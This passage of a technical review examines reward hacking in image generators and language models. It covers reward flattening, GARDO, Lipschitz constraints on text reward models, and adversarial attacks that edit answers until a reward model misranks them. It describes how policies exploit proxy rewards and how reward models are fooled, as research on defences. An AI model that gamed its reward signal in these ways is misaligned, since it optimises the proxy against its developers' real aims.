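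Flattening removes narrow peaks in the reward, but it doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant or remove broad errors. If the generator's image is on the side of a peak narrower than ρ, the step δ moves it off the peak to where the score is flat, so the generator has no gradient to follow. On a long, even slope, the gradient is the same before and after the step, so the generator climbs just as fast as it would without flattening. For example, flattening turns r(x) = 100x into 100x − 100ρ, which still has a slope of 100.

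The second half of the method applies the same idea to the generator's weights:

ε = −ρ_w · ∇_θ r / ‖∇_θ r‖

This follows *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a technique that trains a network to keep a low loss even after a small worst-case change to its weights. Changing the weights also changes the image, but only in ways the generator can produce, whereas δ can be any pattern of pixels. Each update combines the two:

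1. Generate an image from random noise and a prompt.
2. Compute δ from the score's gradient with respect to the image.
3. Compute ε from the score's gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Generate the image again with weights θ + ε, add δ to it, and score the result.
5. Backpropagate that score, treating ε as a constant, and apply the update to the original weights θ.

The reward model needs no retraining, but the generator must run twice per update.

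Kim and Sim tried radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01 for both ρ and ρ_w. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values, so a change of length 0.01 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.00001, far less than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless their software scales the perturbation differently, δ can remove only extremely narrow peaks in the reward. A large benefit would then mean that the reward's gradient changes over very short distances, or that the perturbation helps training in some other way.

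### Does sharpness predict worse images?

The case for flattening begins with the correlations mentioned earlier between sharpness and the scores of two reward models, −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. Both come from one set-up, in which Kim and Sim used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on a third reward model, HPSv2.

Sharpness and image quality may therefore be correlated only because both changed during training. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure of sharpness over multi-step versions because it correlated best with the other scores, so the reported figures are somewhat inflated.

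A better test would hold training time fixed. Researchers could take many images from one checkpoint, match them on HPSv2 score, and ask people whether the images with sharper scores look worse. They could also train several generators with different random seeds and compare them after the same number of updates.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPD test prompts. HPSv2.1 is the score used in training, and the other scores are used for evaluation. Each cell shows the result without flattening, then with it.

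| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 or 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 or 1.452 |

Where the last column shows more than one value, the paper reports conflicting numbers. For DRTune, the main results list 1.452, but the text and the ablation both give 0.903, which is much more plausible. For ReFL, the main results list 0.903 and the ablation lists 0.932.

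Some of the printed gains are also wrong, so it is safer to calculate them from the absolute scores. For Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a newer generator, the printed gains in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward are the same as those for another generator, SDXL. Flattening raised DRTune's HPSv2.1 score on SD3 from 31.31 to 31.86, a gain of 0.55, but the printed gain is 1.38.

Flattening the reward helped AlignProp most. Without flattening, AlignProp raised the HPSv2.1 score by 1.36 points over the original generator but lowered PickScore by 0.34, which looks like mild exploitation. With flattening, all three scores rose well above the original generator's. The gains were smaller on newer generators. On SD3, for instance, ReFL and DRTune with flattened rewards both reached a PickScore of 22.41, compared with 22.40 before training.

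### Less exploitation or better optimisation?

A defence against exploitation should raise the true reward at a given proxy score. With AlignProp, flattening also raised the proxy score, HPSv2.1, by 7.09 points. Without flattening, AlignProp barely increased that score, while ReFL gained more than 11 points. Flattening may therefore mainly have fixed a training method that was working badly.

The table gives no sign that flattening made each point of proxy reward more trustworthy. At a given score on HPSv2.1, the proxy, flattened AlignProp and flattened DRaFT-LV did about as well on PickScore and ImageReward as unflattened generators, or slightly worse. Among the unflattened runs, DRaFT-LV reached 26.87 on HPSv2.1 and 20.67 on PickScore, and ReFL reached 34.95 and 21.96. A straight line between them predicts a PickScore of 21.49 at flattened AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score of 32.02, and the actual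 value was 21.53. The same method predicts an ImageReward of 0.55, against an actual 0.53. For flattened DRaFT-LV, it predicts a PickScore of 20.90 and an ImageReward of 0.24, against actual values of 20.91 and 0.19. The comparison is rough because it mixes different training methods and relies on a line through two points.

Better optimisation explains two other results less well. Kim and Sim show a DRaFT-LV run in which HPSv2.1 rose while the other scores and the visible quality of the images fell, and a run with a flattened reward in which all the scores rose. Optimising further in the same direction would have made the first run worse.

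They also measured how far the trained generators' images had drifted from the original generator's, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares image features between two sets of pictures. Flattening reduced ReFL's FID from 76.36 to 48.70, which extra optimisation alone would not be expected to do, but DRTune's rose from 88.82 to 92.92. FID and a related measure, the kernel inception distance, give different answers about which unflattened method had drifted further, so neither is strong evidence.

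The choice of judges adds more uncertainty. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes PickScore and the HPS models as fine-tuned versions of the same image-and-text network, CLIP. If HPSv2 and PickScore overrate the same kind of image, a generator can exploit both and appear to improve.

Kim and Sim also chose the two radii using the HPD test prompts and the same three scores they report, but left the original methods' settings unchanged. This gives the flattened versions an advantage, though probably not enough to explain AlignProp's result.

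### Which perturbation does the work?

Kim and Sim repeated the Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments with each of the two perturbations alone. For AlignProp, perturbing only the image raised HPSv2.1 from 25.12 to 30.98, perturbing only the weights raised it to 31.56, and doing both raised it to 32.02. (The unflattened score differs slightly from the one in the main results.) Either perturbation alone gives most of the improvement, so the experiment does not isolate the reward's steepness with respect to pixels as the cause. Researchers also study weight perturbation in language-model training, where they look directly at flatness in the policy's parameters.

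DRTune benefited less. Each perturbation alone lowered its PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and using both only brought it back to 21.92. A larger image perturbation also did not help. On SD3, DRTune with ρ = 0.1 scored 31.20 on HPSv2.1 and 22.25 on PickScore, slightly below its scores of 31.31 and 22.33 without flattening.

The ablation lacks a control with random perturbations. Replacing δ and ε with random vectors of the same lengths would keep the noise in training but remove the worst-case direction. If AlignProp improved as much, the gain would come from noisy or more stable training rather than from avoiding sharp peaks. A second useful control would be to stop each run at the same HPSv2.1 score and have people compare the images.

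In a study by Kim and Sim, seventeen annotators compared images from flattened and unflattened versions of ReFL and DRTune on SDXL and SD3. The annotators preferred the flattened version in 57.2% to 65.4% of comparisons of visual quality, and in 56.9% to 67.9% for how well the image matched the prompt. All eight results favour flattening, and human preferences are much closer to the true reward than another model's score is. But the study was too small to settle the matter, as Kim and Sim acknowledge, and it left out AlignProp. It also did not match the generators on proxy score, so the annotators may have preferred the flattened versions because training had improved them more.

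### Flattening cannot preserve variety by itself

Many papers on image generation use "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety, as when every prompt for a dog yields the same dog in the same pose. Clark and colleagues treat this collapse as a sign that the reward is deficient. Jena and colleagues argue that it would occur even with a better reward, because it follows from maximising an average score.

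In Jena and colleagues' proof, a generator's average score cannot exceed the highest score of any single image. If one image has the highest score for a prompt, the generator reaches the maximum only by producing that image every time, even if another image scores 0.99 and the best scores 1. Clark and colleagues had tried randomly dropping out parts of the reward model, but Jena and colleagues point out that this only creates a new reward with its own best image.

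Flattening replaces an image's score with the lowest score near it. Each image still gets its own score, so perfect optimisation would still lead the generator to produce only one image for each prompt. Real training stops well before that point, and flattening may slow the collapse. But if designers want variety, their true reward depends on the whole set of images, and no score computed separately for each image can express it.

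*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes both collapse and poor quality to training methods that apply the same reward across consecutive denoising steps, although early and late steps do different work. This repetition cannot be the whole cause, because some methods that collapsed in the tests by Clark and colleagues backpropagate through only the last step.

### Exploitation without gradients

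Image generators also exploit rewards when training doesn't use the rewards' gradients. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, which uses only the scores. One reward used optical character recognition (OCR) to measure how accurately the generator rendered requested text. Without a KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

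Steep peaks in the reward are a poor explanation for this failure. The OCR score measures only the text, so an ugly picture of a shop with a perfectly legible sign gets the maximum score, and so do nearly all the pictures close to it. Even the lowest score in that neighbourhood is high, so flattening the reward would change almost nothing.

GARDO tries to identify such images by comparing the training reward with two other reward models. Its uncertainty score is the share of the batch that an image beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image scores 0.70 if it beats 95% of the batch on OCR, the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the others. GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of them, so that the policy can still improve on the rest. It also replaces the reference generator with a recent copy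 of the policy whenever the two differ too much, and gives extra weight to good images that look unlike others for the same prompt.

The OCR results after 600 updates were:

| Training | OCR accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
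| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept almost all of the gain in text accuracy with little or no loss on the other measures. The table omits the aesthetic score and ImageReward because GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. On a second task, which rewarded correct object counts and positions, GARDO matched unpenalised GRPO's training score of 0.95 and scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with GRPO's 6.73. The original generator scored 9.70, so some exploitation probably remained.

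He and colleagues also found that reward normalisation contributes to the problem. When all the images for a prompt get nearly the same score, dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. Removing this division from unpenalised GRPO raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 on the OCR task, while accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

### Limiting the shift in what the generator produces

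A generator can follow an unflattened reward's gradient without collapsing if something else keeps it near its starting point. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined the reward gradient with a KL penalty at each denoising step. They report that ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores but prompt alignment and variety fell sharply, while their own method also reached high scores and preserved variety. This weakens the claim that sharp reward gradients are enough to cause hacking, although the penalty may work partly by keeping the generator away from the sharp regions.

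In practice, KL penalties for diffusion models penalise differences in how the fine-tuned and original generators remove noise, even when the finished images are equally varied. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore added a penalty on the finished images. One version lowers an image's reward if its features are close to the average for a group of images generated from the same prompt. An image's reward then depends on what else the generator produces, so always repeating the best image is not necessarily optimal. This avoids the assumption behind the proof by Jena and colleagues.

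At equal training reward, the method increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the original generator by up to 12%, compared with generators trained with a KL penalty alone. Equal reward means that neither generator had optimised the proxy further than the other, which rules out the main alternative explanation for Kim and Sim's results.

Kim and Sim criticise GARDO for needing extra components but do not compare RSA-FT with it experimentally. GARDO can catch a broad error if its other judges don't share it, while RSA-FT's flattening can remove a narrow peak even if every judge has the same one. Since flattening changes only the reward signal, a developer could also combine it with a KL penalty or a penalty on lost variety. Comparing the combination with each part alone, at equal proxy reward, would show whether flattening adds any protection once the generator's drift is limited.

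## Do smoothness constraints protect reward models that score text?

There is little direct evidence that smoothness constraints protect reward models that score text. Researchers have made these models harder to fool by training them on altered or adversarial answers, and policies trained against those models did somewhat better. But none of the papers described here applies a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation to a language reward model and then trains a policy against it. One obstacle is that limiting the slope requires a measure of distance between texts, and the obvious measures give conflicting results.

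### How far apart are two sentences?

Compare the sentence "The drug is safe for children" with two others:

- a negation, "The drug is not safe for children"
- a paraphrase, "Children can take the medicine without danger"

If the first sentence is true, its negation should score lower, say by 2 points, and its paraphrase should score about the same. A useful distance would put the negation far from the first sentence and the paraphrase close to it.

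*Edit distance* does the opposite. It counts the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so the negation is 1 edit away and the paraphrase is 7. A reward model needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 2 per edit to score the negation correctly, and that constant allows the paraphrase to score up to 14 points too high or too low.

Any two different texts are at least 1 edit apart. If scores run from 0 to 10, the reward's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 10 per edit, even with no other constraint. But a single edit could still raise a policy's score by the full 10 points.

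Another option is to measure distance between *token embeddings*. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each one by a list of numbers called its embedding. These numbers vary continuously, so the reward has a gradient with respect to them, which an engineer could penalise. But if we compare two texts position by position, inserting "not" shifts every later word, so "safe" lines up with "not", and "for" with "safe". The distance therefore depends heavily on where the new word goes. Averaging the embeddings over the whole text avoids the shift but makes the measured change small. In a 300-word answer, one extra word moves the average by only 1/301 of the distance between that word's embedding and the old average.

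A third option is to use the network's own summary of the text. As Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe, a typical reward model computes a list of numbers h, the last *hidden state*, and takes a weighted sum of them:

r = w · h

The reward's slope with respect to the hidden state h is exactly the length of w, so it is easy to limit. But limiting it does not limit how far a small change in the text moves h. If w has length 1, the reward has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in hidden-state distance, yet a typo that moves h by 50 in the direction of w still changes the score by 50 points.

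*Similarity of meaning* is closest to what we want, since it should place the paraphrase near the original and the negation far from it. Measuring it usually takes another learned model, which makes its own mistakes. The true reward can also depend on wording, so two paraphrases may deserve different scores if the designers want short or polite answers.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

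A transformer's attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole text. A larger dot product between two tokens' vectors gives a larger weight. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

The simplest case shows why. Let each token be a single number, and let the weight of token j in the new value of token i be proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). Take three tokens with the values 0, c and −c. All the dot products with the first token are 0, so the three weights are equal and its new value is the mean, 0. If we now raise the first token slightly above 0, the weight on c grows and the weight on −c shrinks. The new value changes at the rate:

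slope = (1 + 2c²)/3

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It gets steeper as the other tokens spread out, so no single constant bounds it for every input. The weights in this layer all equal 1, so spectral normalisation would leave it unchanged. Normalising a transformer's weight matrices therefore doesn't bound its slope unless something else keeps the vectors small.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if every vector stays within a fixed range, but the constant depends on that range. A real reward model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it has some Lipschitz constant. However, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds for attention grow with the size of the vectors and the length of the sequence. A policy that pads its answers would therefore weaken the guarantee on their scores.

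Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product in attention with a squared distance, so that tokens with similar vectors get more weight. If two of the layer's weight matrices are equal, this version's Lipschitz constant has a finite bound over all inputs. For Euclidean distance, the bound grows roughly as √N · log N, where N is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and 64 numbers per attention head, it is about 74 times a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor is 1, multiplying the bounds for ten such layers gives about 5 × 10¹⁸.

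### What a bounded transformer would guarantee

Newhouse and colleagues kept dot products but divided them by a larger number and limited the size of the vectors. This did little harm to performance on a small task. Their transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though they caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. On internet text, a bound of 10 cut accuracy almost in half. One of their larger models reached 36.5% accuracy, against 37.4% for a comparable baseline, but its bound was 10¹¹⁰.

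Even a bound of 10 would do little more than cap the range of a reward model's scores. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two texts by the token that changed most, so replacing one token can count as much as replacing all of them. They also cap the embeddings at length 1 (in a rescaled norm), so two tokens are at most 2 apart. A reward model with a bound of 10 could therefore score two answers of equal length up to 20 points apart, even if they differed by a single token. They tested next-token prediction, so the loss of accuracy might differ for a reward model, which only outputs one number.

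*BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified replacements for parts of a transformer. Its theorem is simplest if each block of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The paper acknowledges that nobody can currently prove this for real transformers in a useful norm, so it assumes the Lipschitz property. It does prove local bounds for selected layers of one small language model.

A guarantee of stability would not make the scores correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong on similar inputs. Likewise, if a reward model gives a nonsensical answer 10 points and one edit can change the score by at most 2, every text one edit away scores at least 8, even if it is equally nonsensical.

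The limit does guarantee that a few edits cannot reverse a large difference in score. If a bad answer trails a good one by 6 points, it needs at least 3 edits to catch up. Researchers can test robustness by counting how many edits a bad answer needs to overtake a good one.

### Training on altered text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran this test on reward models trained in several ways. Each training method exposes the model to a different kind of change:

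- **Embedding perturbation** moves the token embeddings a short distance in the direction that raises the training loss most.
- **String edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Token replacement** uses the reward's gradient to pick new tokens that are likely to raise the score.
- **Content injection** inserts an unrelated sentence.
- **Paraphrasing** uses another language model to reword the answer.

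For string edits, token replacement and content injection, they add this term to the training loss:

w · max(0, r(altered answer) − r(original answer))²

The penalty for randomly damaged text works like a one-sided slope penalty, except that it measures the change in score between two real texts instead of a gradient. It penalises any increase in score after the damage, on the reasonable assumption that random damage rarely improves an answer. For paraphrases, the penalty is the squared difference in score, whether the score rises or falls.

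Embedding perturbation is the closest of these methods to a gradient penalty. For a small radius ε, training on the worst nearby embeddings adds a penalty of about ε times the slope of the loss. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is (1 − p) times the slope of the score difference, where p is the predicted probability that people prefer the better answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. The method therefore does little to reduce the slope for pairs that the model already ranks confidently, and it sets no upper limit on the slope.

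Tamber and colleagues trained reward models with 3 billion parameters and attacked them on 100 prompts, each with one preferred answer and three rejected ones. Every model ranked the preferred answer first before the attack. A search then edited a rejected answer up to 512 times in succession, and succeeded if that answer scored higher than the preferred one. The search used string edits, gradient-guided replacements, or replacements that another language model proposed to fit the context. In a separate attack, the researchers inserted random sentences into preferred answers and counted how often the score rose.

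The table shows how often each attack succeeded at medium training strength. The average number of edits, counting each failure as 512, is in brackets.

| Training | String edits | Gradient-guided replacement | Context-based replacement | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
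| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Token replacement | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Content injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrasing | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training slowed most attacks but did not stop them. The context-based attack still succeeded 97% of the time against the best model. Tamber and colleagues allowed a very large number of edits because a lower limit can make a weak model look robust.

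The number of edits also matters for the steep-peak hypothesis. If a rejected answer starts 5 points behind the preferred one and overtakes it after 50 edits, it has gained about 0.1 points per edit on average. A slope limit loose enough to let the score change sharply when a single "not" reverses an answer's meaning would easily allow this attack, as it would the earlier length bias.

### Which kinds of robustness transfer?

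Tamber and colleagues also varied the strength of each training method and measured how well it correlated with robustness to each attack. For reward models, the strength of embedding perturbation correlated with resistance to the three editing attacks at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.17. The correlations were much higher for training on string edits, at 0.92, 0.86 and 0.67. They were also higher for content injection training, at 0.64, 0.46 and 0.43, even though it shows the model no small edits.

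The method closest to a gradient penalty gave the reward model some protection, but less than training on actual text changes did. It also gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences. This may be because inserting a sentence changes many tokens at once and shifts the rest, so the edited text is far from the original in embedding space.

Transfer also depended on what the model was for, so the good transfer in reward models may not hold for other designs. In tests on rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, stronger content injection training was associated with slightly *less* resistance to string edits.

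Paraphrase training barely helped. Its correlations with resistance to the editing attacks were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.09, and Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combined method. This is disappointing, because similarity of meaning seemed the most sensible measure of distance between texts. Paraphrase training probably helped so little because good paraphrases are fluent, while many of the attacks make text less fluent. A reward model can learn to score fluent rewordings consistently without learning anything about damaged text.

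None of this reduced accuracy much. The models' average accuracy on two sets of human and benchmark preferences was 63.3% with ordinary training and 62.9% with the combined method.

### Do the policies improve?

Tamber and colleagues then trained language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters against the ordinary and combined reward models. Before training, they put the rewards on a common scale using each reward's mean and standard deviation on the initial policy's answers. A change of scale alone is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

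Another language model judged the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. These are the results for the medium-strength reward model, where β is the weight of the KL penalty:

| Comparison | β | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward vs no reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% | +0.29 |
| Ordinary reward vs no reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% | +0.21 |
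| Combined reward vs ordinary reward | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Combined reward vs ordinary reward | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |

The combined reward gave a small but statistically significant improvement. The policies trained on it also tended to have a lower KL divergence per token from the initial policy. Staying closer probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because doubling the KL weight with the ordinary reward reduced the margin over the initial policy from 0.29 to 0.21.

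The same figures make it hard to say that the combined reward prevented overoptimisation. If training on the ordinary reward at β = 0.01 had already taken the policy past its peak quality, a stronger penalty should have improved the result, but it made the result worse. The gain may simply come from a better reward model. A longer run, with people or a gold model scoring the answers throughout, would show whether the combined reward delays the point where quality starts to fall.

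The policy experiments also tested only the combination, so they don't show how much embedding perturbation contributed. Even a clear success would not have been evidence that a slope constraint works on its own, because the combination includes labelled examples of damaged text.

### Searching far from ordinary answers

Tamber and colleagues trained on altered versions of existing answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for bad answers that need not resemble any ordinary one. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Strong disagreement suggests that an answer is unlike the training data and probably bad. They added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each paired with an ordinary answer and marked as rejected, and retrained the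 reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such answers.

Adv-RM adds labelled examples where there were none, which shortens the distance in the earlier error bound for a single output. It does not limit the slope or size of the score.

Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success only if the proxy rated an answer above average while a 70-billion-parameter gold model rated it about two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met this standard on every test prompt, but replacing words with synonyms never did. The worst errors were therefore not next to ordinary answers, where a slope limit is most useful. This doesn't contradict the high success rates that Tamber and colleagues reported, because their attacks could make hundreds of edits and only had to reverse a ranking.

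The method also worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators confirmed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked. Some of the answers that fooled these models just repeated the prompt, contained nonsense or lacked punctuation.

In the gold-model experiments, policies trained with Adv-RM's reward reached a higher final gold reward than those trained ordinarily, with little overoptimisation, but their peak gold reward was only slightly higher. With real preference data and language models as judges, Adv-RM policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training. Like the bounded rewards discussed earlier, Adv-RM mostly prolonged the safe part of training.

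Adv-RM takes 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike. Adv-RM also can't find an error that both reward models share. If both reward length, for example, their scores won't diverge on padded answers.

### Penalising extreme scores

Hong and colleagues limit the size of the scores instead. Their *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation* pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. If one answer scores 40 and the others sum to zero, the total is 40 and the regularisation term penalises it. Two extreme scores with opposite signs can still cancel out, so this isn't a strict cap.

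The method doesn't directly limit slope either. It could reduce slope indirectly, because the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and a very long hidden state can produce an extreme score. Hong and colleagues report that ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of hidden states vary too much, and that their penalty reduces the variation. They identify this variation as the main cause of "over-optimisation", their term for the reward model overfitting its training data rather than a policy exploiting the reward model.

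They also trained policies against reward models with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, their penalty made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate by 7%. The shorter answers suggest that the penalty reduced a length bias, although a change in the reward scale could also have contributed.

*BaseReward* (2025) tested a related penalty on a reward model that scores text and images. The penalty is the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair of answers. A pair scored 103 and 101 gets a penalty of 41,616, while a pair scored 1 and −1 gets none, although Bradley-Terry training treats the two pairs identically. A pair scored 50 and −50 also gets no penalty, so this version centres the scores without limiting the gap between them. The researchers tested several weights for the penalty and left it out of their default settings.

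### Smoothness from one token to the next

A reward model can output a score after every token, but training normally uses only the score at the end. The intermediate scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained them to predict the final score, using two penalties:

- **Smoothness** penalises the squared change in score from each token to the next.
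- **Lookahead consistency** penalises the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final one.

For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average squared change per token fell from 9.18 to 0.06. Accuracy on complete answers hardly changed (92.5% against 92.6%). When the model was given only half of each answer, accuracy rose from 51.1%, about the same as guessing, to 84.7%.

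This kind of smoothness penalty affects when the score changes within an answer, but it doesn't stop two similar answers from getting very different final scores. Suppose two 100-token answers differ only in an early word and end with scores of 5 and −5. If each score moves away from 0 by 0.05 per token, the penalty is only 0.25 per answer, compared with 25 for a single jump to the same score.

With a moderate penalty, the score could still change at important tokens. For example, it fell sharply where an answer listing the Fibonacci sequence gave 10 instead of 8. But too much smoothing reduced accuracy. With the smoothness penalty alone, accuracy on complete answers fell from 92.4% at a weight of 0.1 to 87.3% at a weight of 10.

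The policies that Nikulkov trained with PPO received only the score at the end of the answer, which the smoothness penalty constrains least. In comparisons judged by a language model, the policy trained with the smoother reward model won 33.7% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model won 34.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The main benefit was a 27% cut in peak memory use, because one model could both score finished answers and estimate future reward. The experiment gives no sign that smoothing scores from token to token prevents exploitation.

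### What a direct test would need

Tamber and colleagues' set-up would be a good starting point for testing slope constraints, since it already equalises the scale of the rewards. The simplest version would replace their combined training with a one-sided gradient penalty on the token embeddings. The penalty should act on the score itself, so it doesn't fade when the model becomes confident. A second version would use spectral normalisation together with an attention layer that has a finite Lipschitz bound.

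The experimenters would then need to check what each constraint had changed. They could measure the reward's slope in embedding space and the largest change in score from a single word edit, on the reward model's training answers and on answers from late in policy training. A model with a low slope in embedding space might still change its score sharply when text is inserted. Comparing the constrained model with one trained on altered text would show whether limiting the slope adds anything beyond what labelled examples of bad text provide.

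## Can training steer a language model towards flat regions of the reward?

Training can probably make a small language model less likely to exploit some rewards by penalising steep changes in its average score, but it isn't clear that flatness explains the benefit. Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns from it. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, doesn't need a distance between texts, although the theory behind it does, so it avoids the main difficulty in limiting a text reward model's slope. It worked better than a KL penalty on instruction-following and school mathematics, with policies of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

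### Penalising the policy's gradient

Let θ be the policy's weights and J(θ) the average proxy reward of its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes θ to raise J. Gradient regularisation instead maximises:

J(θ) − λ · ‖∇_θ J(θ)‖²

This gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as the policy's weights change. The gradient penalties described earlier measure how fast a reward model's score changes as its input changes, so they need a differentiable reward model. Gradient regularisation needs only scores, which can come from a rule or a judging model. But it does not remove steep regions from the reward model. It can only make the policy less likely to settle near the ones it reaches.

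The penalty can favour flat peaks because noisy training never holds the weights exactly at the top, where the gradient is zero however sharp the peak is. Suppose there is one weight, θ, with J(θ) = −½cθ², and training keeps θ about 0.1 away from its best value, 0. The squared gradient is then about 0.01 if c = 1 and about 100 if c = 100, so the penalty is much larger for the sharper peak.

Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would take second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

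1. Sample answers, score them, and compute g₁, the gradient of the training loss −J.
2. Move the weights to θ + ε·g₁, which makes the policy slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new weights, using the same answers and scores, and call it g₂.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + λ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference g₂ − g₁ is large where the gradient changes quickly, such as near a sharp peak. If λ = ε, the two g₁ terms cancel and the update is simply g₂. The mathematics experiments set both values to 0.001, so the method computed each update at slightly worse weights. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation, which Kim and Sim used for the weight perturbation in their image generators.

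Regularisation adds little computation. In one experiment, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds.

### From flat weights to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument connects flatness in the policy's weights to the accuracy of the proxy reward. It builds on *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), which linked flatness in the weights to robustness against changes in the policy's actions. In the paper's simulations, policies with flatter rewards also coped better with changes in the environment and the reward function. But these changes don't depend on what the policy does, whereas exploitation is a search for the reward's errors.

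Ackermann and colleagues model an answer as a point drawn from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean, and the random noise around it, Z, has a fixed spread. They call a maximum flat if small changes to the weights lower the expected proxy reward only slightly. Changing the weights moves the mean answer, so flatness in the weights should imply that the expected reward also falls only slightly when the mean answer moves a distance D. Call the largest such fall q. If the proxy reward is beta-smooth, its slope at the mean answer is then at most:

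G = q/D + beta·D/2 + beta·E‖Z‖

The term q/D is the average slope over the distance D, and beta·D/2 accounts for changes in the slope over that distance. The last term is needed because q measures an average over the policy's noise, which can hide steepness at a single point.

The slope can grow by at most beta per unit of distance from the mean. So if two answers no more than δ apart differ by more than K in proxy reward, at least one of them must be further than r = (K/δ − G)/beta from the mean. The probability P of drawing such a pair is at most 2·Pr(‖Z‖ > r).

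For example, suppose answers are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, and beta = 1, D = 0.5, K = 2 and δ = 1. Then P is at most 0.54 if the expected reward can fall by q = 0.4, and at most 0.04 if it can fall by only 0.1.

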